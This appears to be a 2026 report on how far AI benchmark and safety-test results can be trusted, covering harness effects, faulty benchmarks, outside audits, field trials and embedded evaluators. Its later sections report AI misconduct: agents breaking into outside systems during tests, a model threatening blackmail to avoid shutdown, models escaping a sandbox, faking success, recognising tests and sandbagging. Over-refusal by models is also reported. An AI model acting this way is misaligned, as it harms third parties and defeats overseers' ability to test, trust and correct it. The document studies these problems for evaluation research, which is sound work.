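In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out as it plays. It ran the tests itself, with the same model on the same hidden games, and the harness accounted for most of the difference in results.

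| Harness | What the model keeps as it plays | Reasoning setting | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to write | Maximum | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations condensed | High | 99.9% | About $19,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations condensed | None | 96.7% | |

The scores and costs of the two main runs are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last row is from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning set to none than in the standard harness with it set to maximum. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in the adapter.

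Neither score is wrong. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing them. The adapter better shows what Astra can do with software suited to it. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness roughly five weeks earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI had an obvious interest in arguing this, but the Astra results suggest that it was right about the size of the effect.

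For a dangerous ability, the higher score would matter more, because an attacker has no reason to use a harness that makes a model forget its own reasoning. An outsider who had run only the standard harness on a test of hacking skill would have greatly underestimated the danger.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's rather than 13 times, which is still a very large improvement.

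### Comparisons with rival models

A developer's announcement usually includes scores for competitors, and these deserve as much scrutiny as the scores for its own model. Fortune (2026) compared several snapshots of OpenAI's page on Astra. On one evaluation, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78% in under three hours and was 83% the next day. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI gave to journalists and 99.99% on the live page. OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal, but this doesn't explain why a rival's score kept changing after publication.

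In other cases, outside results agree closely. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, Anthropic gave Astra a score of 57.9%. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave it 60%. Ordinary variation between runs could explain a gap this small. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it had a motive to make Astra look worse, but the close agreement suggests that any such bias was slight. This comparison covers only one model on one test of programming skill, and it isn't evidence about Anthropic's safety results for its own models.

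Most developers don't make comparison scores easy to check. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 22 of them, the developers had copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, where test conditions may have differed. Only eight teams re-ran all the models they compared under one set-up, and only eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Open-weight models are the easiest for outsiders to test because nobody needs the developer's permission, so the lack of outside results must have other causes as well, such as the cost of testing or a lack of interest.

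### When the test itself is wrong

A re-run keeps the tasks and the answer key, so it also keeps their mistakes. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, but in January 2026 Epoch found faults in two of the 50 hardest. In one, five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had received no credit for correct answers because of a fault in the grading software. In the other, the problem contained an error. Epoch also found an error in a public sample problem, where several models had been marked wrong for correctly answering the question as written.

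These turned out to be a small part of the trouble. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version after finding errors in 42% of the 350 problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Many laboratories could have re-run the earlier version and got identical scores without noticing the errors.

Both of the o3 scores came from versions of the test that predated this correction. It is unclear how much the errors lowered them, because some errors may not have affected the marking. As a rough upper estimate, if every faulty problem was impossible to answer correctly and the rest were of typical difficulty, a model that scored 10% would have solved about 17% of the sound problems. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcement, the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings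 broadly similar. The old version was therefore a fair guide to which model was better, but a worse guide to how good each model was, which is what matters for a danger threshold.

OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole set, so even a perfect programmer might not have scored much above 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores, and re-running the test would not reveal this or the faulty checks.

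OpenAI audited problems that models failed. This is an efficient way to find checks that are too strict, but it won't find checks that are too lenient, because those appear among the problems that models pass. A developer has more reason to investigate a failure than a success, so audits of this kind will tend to raise scores even when everyone involved is honest. The same caution applies to OpenAI's audit later that year of SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer instead has more reason to look for faults in the problems that its model solved.

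### Outside checks of safety claims

Safety claims are harder to check than mathematics scores, and most published checks don't repeat the developer's test. OpenAI made a typical claim when it announced Astra. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0%.

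The 0% is stronger evidence if it comes from more runs. With no violations in 30 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, while with none in 300 it could be as high as about 1%. To repeat the comparison exactly, an outsider would need OpenAI's tasks and a copy of Sol without its safeguards. An outsider with neither could write new tasks instead, which might be more useful because a model that never oversteps on one company's tasks may do so on someone else's.

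OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, so they made few errors but were often unhelpful.

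In the Forum's terms, this was a robustness assessment. The models were the ones the public used, but the tasks, harness and grading came from a competitor. The exchange could reveal problems that the developer hadn't looked for, and a competitor has little reason to overlook them. Neither company repeated the other's tests, so the exchange couldn't confirm any particular figure in their system cards. The companies also couldn't examine each other's training data or unreleased models. Each had developed its tests while working on its own models, so some differences in results may reflect how well a test suited a model.

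OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss, its downloadable model, towards harmful uses to test whether a malicious person could train it to reach the company's High danger level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI chose a methodology review for this work, and over several weeks it gave outside assessors records of the test runs and details of the training method. The model, the training and the data all came from OpenAI, so there was no second result to compare with OpenAI's.

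The assessors could judge whether the method was reasonable, but they couldn't find out whether a different team would have made the model more dangerous, which was the point of the exercise. They also depended on OpenAI for a complete set of records. Anyone with enough computing power could try the experiment after the release, but it would be too late to withdraw the model because people would already have copies.

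METR has done holistic reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its review of a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's reasoning. Checking the reasoning is valuable because a weak argument can lead to a correct conclusion by luck and might fail for the next model. But a reviewer who works mainly from a company's documents has a limited view of its safeguards, because the Forum warns that such documents describe intended designs and reveal little about how systems perform under stress.

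More access doesn't always settle the matter, as METR found with the confidential evidence on the pace of Anthropic's research.

| Check | What stayed the same | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models | The public models | The figures in each other's system cards |
| Review of gpt-oss testing | Everything, since OpenAI supplied it all | Whether another team could make the model more dangerous |
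| METR's reviews of risk reports | Anthropic's evidence and its account of its safeguards | How the safeguards perform under stress |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. The levels range from audits that depend heavily on information the company provides to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. A favourable review today is therefore mostly evidence that the company's reasoning is sound if its facts are right.

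### Why many safety tests can't be re-run

Some test questions are dangerous to publish. A list of questions about how to evade the screening of DNA orders could help someone who wanted to do it, and a marking guide with the correct answers would be worse. Publishing harmless questions causes problems too, because they may end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators can share questions privately, but then only a few approved groups can repeat the test.

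Keeping problems secret can also make a test harder to run properly. To protect the FrontierMath problems, Epoch tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through another provider, Fireworks, rather than DeepSeek's own service. The connection failed so often that Epoch had to use a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise. OpenAI owns the commissioned problems, so Epoch can't share them with other testers without written permission.

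Many safety results come from versions of a model that the public never sees, such as a training snapshot or a helpful-only model. An outsider who tests the public model is then testing a different system, as the o3 case shows. The developer could give outsiders access to the original version, but a model without safeguards is dangerous if misused, and the Forum says that assessors should first show that they can keep it secure.

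Other results come from data that a company can't easily release. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety filters came from monitoring its own staff, whose conversations may contain trade secrets and personal information. An outsider could examine the records under supervision but couldn't reproduce them, because the events happened only once.

Even a tester with the right model and the right questions may not know exactly what the developer did. Re-running the test requires the prompts, the scoring guide and settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The Forum says such complete documentation is often difficult to obtain. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Without those details, an outsider who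 gets a different result can't show that the developer was wrong, and the developer can always blame the outsider's set-up.

Technical failures can lower the score an outsider gets. When Epoch tested a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, 21 of the 290 problems failed for technical reasons even after at least ten attempts each, and Epoch marked them as incorrect. A later run did not have these failures. For xAI's Grok 4, connection errors affected eight of the 48 hardest problems. Epoch published these details, so readers can allow for them. In a test for dangerous abilities, a tester who kept less careful records might take a connection failure as evidence that the model is harmless.

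Cost also limits re-runs. ARC Prize's two main Astra runs cost about $45,000 together and covered only one model on one test. Few universities could pay that much every time a company released a model.

Some of these obstacles are much harder to remove than others. Nobody should publish the marking guide for a test on evading DNA screening, but a developer could easily publish the prompts and settings for its programming tests. Danger and privacy justify some of the secrecy in a system card, but they are poor reasons to leave out the number of runs.

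### What companies promise

AI companies' safety policies contain few commitments to let outsiders repeat the companies' tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether outsiders would replicate the company's tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic scored highest, at 50%, followed by OpenAI at 25%. Both companies left that decision to themselves.

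In their policies, the companies promise even less for tests of safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from misusing a model. Anthropic again scored 50%, for committing to share evaluation materials publicly. OpenAI scored 25% because it would work with outside testers if it considered this necessary and high-quality testing was available. The other ten companies scored 10% or less. No company scored above 25% on letting outsiders vet or help design its tests of dangerous abilities, and all 12 scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

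The scores measure companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do. For example, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release even though OpenAI's policy made such testing discretionary. A company could also make a firm promise and break it. The scoring involved judgement, and Stelling and colleagues don't report any measure of agreement between scorers, such as kappa, in their main results. The policies have also changed since 2025, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

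A written commitment still matters because a company with full discretion can invite outsiders to repeat tests where its model fell well below a danger threshold, then decide there isn't time for those where it fell just short. The Forum considers re-runs most useful in the close cases.

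## Do test results predict what happens in real use?

Ten universities could re-run a developer's questions about laboratory methods and all get the same score without learning whether beginners get further in a laboratory with the model than without it. Finding that out requires field validation, which compares the score with what people achieve under ordinary conditions.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that safety research should pay more attention to uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using a model. A model can know a great deal and still provide little uplift, perhaps because a search engine would have helped almost as much, or because the person gets stuck on something the model can't do for them.

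An example shows how much such a bottleneck can matter. Suppose a project has one stage that depends on knowledge and two that depend on practical skill. A beginner succeeds at the first stage half of the time and at each of the others a quarter of the time, so they finish about 3% of projects. A model that raises success at the first stage to 95% would do very well on a written test, but the beginner would still finish only about 6% of projects.

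### Beginners in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025, leading AI models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to see whether the models helped beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

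The team chose models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for their scores on biology benchmarks, including one about assembling DNA, and used them without safety classifiers. The trial was therefore a fairly direct test of whether those scores predict how much the models help beginners.

| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The team's assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
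| Forecast by subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people finished, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate from 6.6% to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI gave no help, though it does count against the large effect that the forecasters expected.

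Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because completion rates turned out to be very low, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

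The chat records suggest why strong benchmark scores didn't carry over. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI ordered materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. An expert might have spotted these errors, but a beginner may not know that an answer is wrong or what to ask next. Experts write most benchmark questions and use technical language, so the tests don't measure this difficulty. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

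The trial may also have understated what a more skilled user could achieve. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture to them. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

The study was more independent than a developer's own test, although the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, helped fund it and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them, which left little room for favouritism.

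The trial used models that are now old, beginning with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and adding GPT-5 only in the last weeks. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, because the interval still includes a substantial benefit. It is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable and may be easier for beginners to use.

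### Programmers at work

Software is much easier to study because researchers can watch people do their ordinary jobs without endangering anyone. METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took about 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

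AI models were already scoring well on programming benchmarks, and most earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster. But many of those experiments used artificial tasks. A benchmark task usually comes with a clear description and an automatic check, whereas a programmer on a mature project also has to meet unwritten standards and fit the change into a large body of existing code. The programmers in METR's trial knew their code so well that they may have had unusually little to gain from AI. There were also only sixteen of them, too few to represent programmers in general.

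*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that METR's follow-up trial found a much weaker effect among newly recruited programmers. It adds that METR warned of selection effects and called the results "very weak evidence". Selection can seriously distort this kind of trial. If the programmers who benefit most from AI refuse to do half of their tasks without it, the results from those who remain will understate how useful AI is.

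A larger study followed programmers without assigning them to groups. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, along with records of their AI use. They compared matched developers before and after they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work on their own. Together, the three generations increased commits, which are saved changes to code, by 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases, the finished versions that other people can use, rose by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise.

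Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks, since someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and judge whether it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither replaces the other well. In the standard economic formula, if the two start out equally important, multiplying AI effort by 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises output by about 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The two may not be equally important in practice, but the calculation shows how a 180% increase in one activity could become a 30% increase in releases.

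Because nobody assigned the tools at random, some of the 180% may reflect programmers who adopted an agent just as they were starting a busy period. A busy period would probably have increased projects and releases too, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them and commits. Some releases may take longer to appear, which could explain part of the gap.

Other field data also show coding activity growing faster than its results. *Vibe Coding* cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI for 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change all grew several times faster. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' online code contributions by only 3.6%.

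A developer that reports a high programming score may therefore be right that its model writes good code, even if a customer using it ships little more software. Field results also vary, from a slowdown in METR's trial to a near tripling of commits, because the studies used different tools, people and measures. "Productivity in real use" therefore needs as precise a definition as any benchmark.

### Agents that attempt research

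The same bottleneck may apply to AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet published, so the agents could not have seen the answers in their training data. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' original authors then graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

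The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. The original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. A benchmark of well-defined engineering tasks would have measured only the part of the work that the agents did well.

Two papers are a very small sample. If the agents could succeed on half of all such papers, they would still fail on both about a quarter of the time. The graders knew the subject very well, but they had already reached their own answers and may have judged a different approach too harshly. Kirgis and colleagues describe their evidence as early.

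The finding by Kirgis and colleagues doesn't contradict Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, because much of the work that Claude leads may be engineering with a clear goal. According to thezvi, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Researchers could work that much faster if AI did most of the engineering while people still chose the questions and judged the answers. METR was also studying newer models than Kirgis and colleagues did.

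### From one prompt to a whole conversation

Tests of behaviour have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model did the right thing with a specific input. One of the paper's recommendations, which are based on the company's own experience, is to stop relying on tests that send a single prompt and grade a single reply, since people often extract harmful information little by little.

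Kumari describes the paper's example of a user who presents a romance scam as a search for a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question sounds innocent, but the whole conversation shows that the user is looking for vulnerable people. Anthropic tests for this by having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes, so the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

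A model that scores well on single prompts can still fail often in long conversations. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single prompts involving clear risk to the user. If each reply had an independent 1.4% chance of being inappropriate, about a quarter of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one inappropriate reply. The real figure could be lower if the model understands the situation and handles it well throughout, or higher if a determined user keeps pushing. We can't tell which from the single-prompt score. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, studied 15 models and found that their resistance to single-prompt attacks did not reliably predict their resistance to attacks spread over several prompts.

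A simulated conversation only approximates a real one. The AI model that plays the user may escalate faster or more predictably than a real person, and another AI model usually grades the result. Anthropic wants subject experts to help define a good reply. Kumari cites one figure for agreement between an AI judge and experts, which comes from TASTE, a separate Anthropic test of judging proposals for safety research. In that test, a model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases, which would be a kappa of only 0.20 if each case was a choice between two equally common options. Because the task was so different, the figure is weak evidence of how well AI models grade conversations.

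Small changes to a test can also change its results a great deal. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on how the options are arranged. Real users don't give a model a list of options, so a score that changes with their arrangement is a weak guide to real use. The instructions a model receives can matter even more. Anthropic's Siren test gives models routine work in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed computing environment, with something useful left outside it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) includes Anthropic's summary of the results, in which recent Claude models looked or reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of runs, but in only about 2% or fewer when their instructions described the sandbox and its rules. To predict what customers will see, one would have to know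 how many of them write such instructions.

The product built around a model also affects how the model behaves. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it used the versions available to software developers. It cautioned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and safety filters.

Some tests are designed to find out whether a model can behave in a certain way, not how often it does. In 2025, Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the AI down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the researchers had closed off the model's other options until the harmful one was the best left. The study is useful evidence that a model can resort to blackmail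 under extreme pressure, but almost no evidence of how often one would do so in an ordinary office. A report by researchers at the AI Security Institute criticised many studies of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, though it also acknowledged some good practice.

### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to access information about it, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Testing one agent at a time can't show how hundreds will behave together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each step from a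 model to a system to many agents adds sources of variation.

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

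The four incidents occurred in tests, so they can't show how often a customer's agent would do the same thing. A clean test result is also weak evidence about rare events. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one per 47,000. At that rate, a test with 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of including one.

The incidents also showed that developers can misunderstand tests they have already run. One of the four took place in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, when it was assembling material for METR and found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious. That is reassuring, although the search relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by models of its own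 family.

A researcher quoted in *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* wrote that Anthropic's descriptions had led him to expect Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to be very well behaved. When he used them, he found that they often tried to make their work look successful when it wasn't. This is one person's experience, not a measured rate, but it covers many tasks over a long period, which few tests do.

According to Ryan, Anthropic has since tightened its test environments and temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This was sensible, but it makes the remaining tests less like real use, where agents are often online.

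### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each. Suppose a model never breaks its rules when it recognises a test, but breaks them 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will measure a violation rate of 1%. Re-running the tests will produce the same 1%, because the model will still recognise 90% of them.

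Evaluators could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but they have no dependable way to find out. A model may suspect a test without writing that it does. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than it believes. According to Kumari's article on the report, Anthropic also considers its methods for measuring the awareness imperfect.

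A model that believes it is in a simulation may also look more dangerous than it is, because it may take liberties that it wouldn't take with real systems. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been led to believe they were in a simulation when they weren't. In a test for dangerous abilities, a model might instead do poor work deliberately, which is known as sandbagging, perhaps because a low score would lead to less monitoring. Correcting for these effects therefore requires knowing what the model is trying to do as well as what it has noticed about the test.

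Researchers disagree about how much test results can still tell us about real use. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that developers were "losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. The two views are compatible if the evidence is good for today's models but is getting weaker as models become better at recognising tests.

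### Are field trials worth the trouble?

Field trials are slow and expensive. Participants in the biology trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, about 22,600 laboratory hours in total, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Even so, the trial was too small to reliably detect a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, and no developer could run a trial that large before every release.

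Researchers can't ethically run some trials, such as asking volunteers to build a weapon or leaving people in a suicidal crisis with a model that might fail them. Even the biology trial was partly a proxy, because Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus, provided the laboratory and materials, and split the process into separate tasks. The trial didn't test whether a beginner could set up a laboratory and carry out the whole project.

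A trial that finds little effect from 2025 models can't show that 2026 models are safe, so the complaint that results are out of date when they appear is strongest for such trials. But a trial also tests the benchmark, and developers often keep using a benchmark long after they have replaced the model. If models with excellent scores gave beginners little help, readers have a reason to doubt that the same score means a later model would help them much.

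One trial can't show how fast uplift grows as scores rise, because it provides only one pair of results. Researchers would need to repeat the same tasks with later models. Since so few people finish, they could learn more from each participant by recording progress through every step, as Hong and colleagues did. For programming and everyday conversation, developers already have records of real use and could compare them with test results within weeks of a release.

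That comparison comes too late for a biological weapon, because the harm could be done before anyone examined the records. Developers and governments will have to make decisions about that risk using proxies, and they can't assume that proxies always overstate it. The written tests in the biology trial overstated what beginners could do with AI, but a test could understate it if it failed to draw out the model's full ability or if the model detected that it was being tested.

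## How independent are the outside evaluators?

When nobody can check a test against real use, as with biological weapons, the main safeguard against a developer's bias is for somebody else to examine the evidence. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies with some of the access staff have. These embedded evaluators can see much more than testers who receive a finished model and a deadline, but they work in the developer's offices on terms the developer has agreed to.

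An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who chose it and set its questions, what it may see and for how long, whether it may talk freely to staff, who controls what it publishes, and who can end the arrangement. An evaluator can be more independent in some of these respects than in others. METR, for instance, works inside both companies, but on different terms.

### The two programmes

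Both programmes began with promises made on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators as a first step towards slowing the pace of AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-level access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers, Goodfire examines the internal workings of models, and METR and Transluce evaluate models for safety risks. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published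 by NDTV, describes Anthropic's terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work planned at OpenAI.

| Evaluator and host | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the risks of models and company practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review one chapter of the August risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
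| Accenture at Anthropic | Test models, their safeguards and their behaviour | More limited than METR's | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Test four claims about whether models subvert control | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and test monitoring | Model snapshots and records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
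| Transluce at OpenAI | Find gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

### Who pays?

METR does not accept payment for assessing risks, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens can be worth a lot (ARC Prize's bill for two runs of Astra was $45,000). Access probably matters even more, because a group that studies the most advanced models can do little without it. METR therefore has something to lose if it falls out with a developer. It has still publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's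 reasoning about risk.

Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It is less clear whether Accenture meets this standard. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity for this kind of work. Accenture is large enough to manage without Anthropic's business, but it also makes money by helping companies and governments deploy AI, and an alarming report about a leading model could make those customers hesitate. Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too, which would make it less dependent on any one of them but increase its stake in the industry.

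Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, relays in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may still hope for another offer, from OpenAI or a rival, which would give it a reason to stay on good terms with possible buyers.

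Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience and safety improvements as the purpose, which supports his view. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this is mostly supplementation, where outsiders supply expertise the developer lacks. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but readers shouldn't count it as a fourth independent check on OpenAI's claims.

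### Who chooses the evaluators and the questions?

Experts told Reuters they worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Letting a company choose can introduce bias even if every candidate is honest and competent. Suppose the severity with which evaluators judge the same evidence follows a bell curve. A company that always hired the most lenient of four evaluators would get judgements about one standard deviation milder than average. Lawyers can choose expert witnesses in the same way, by picking the one whose judgement most favours their side.

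There is little sign that either company chose its evaluators this way. Both picked METR, even though it had published unwelcome findings about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz, who criticises OpenAI's terms, still calls all four of its partners credible. But in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluation team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The article discloses that Mother Jones belongs to an organisation that has sued OpenAI, but much of the article's argument rests on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published.

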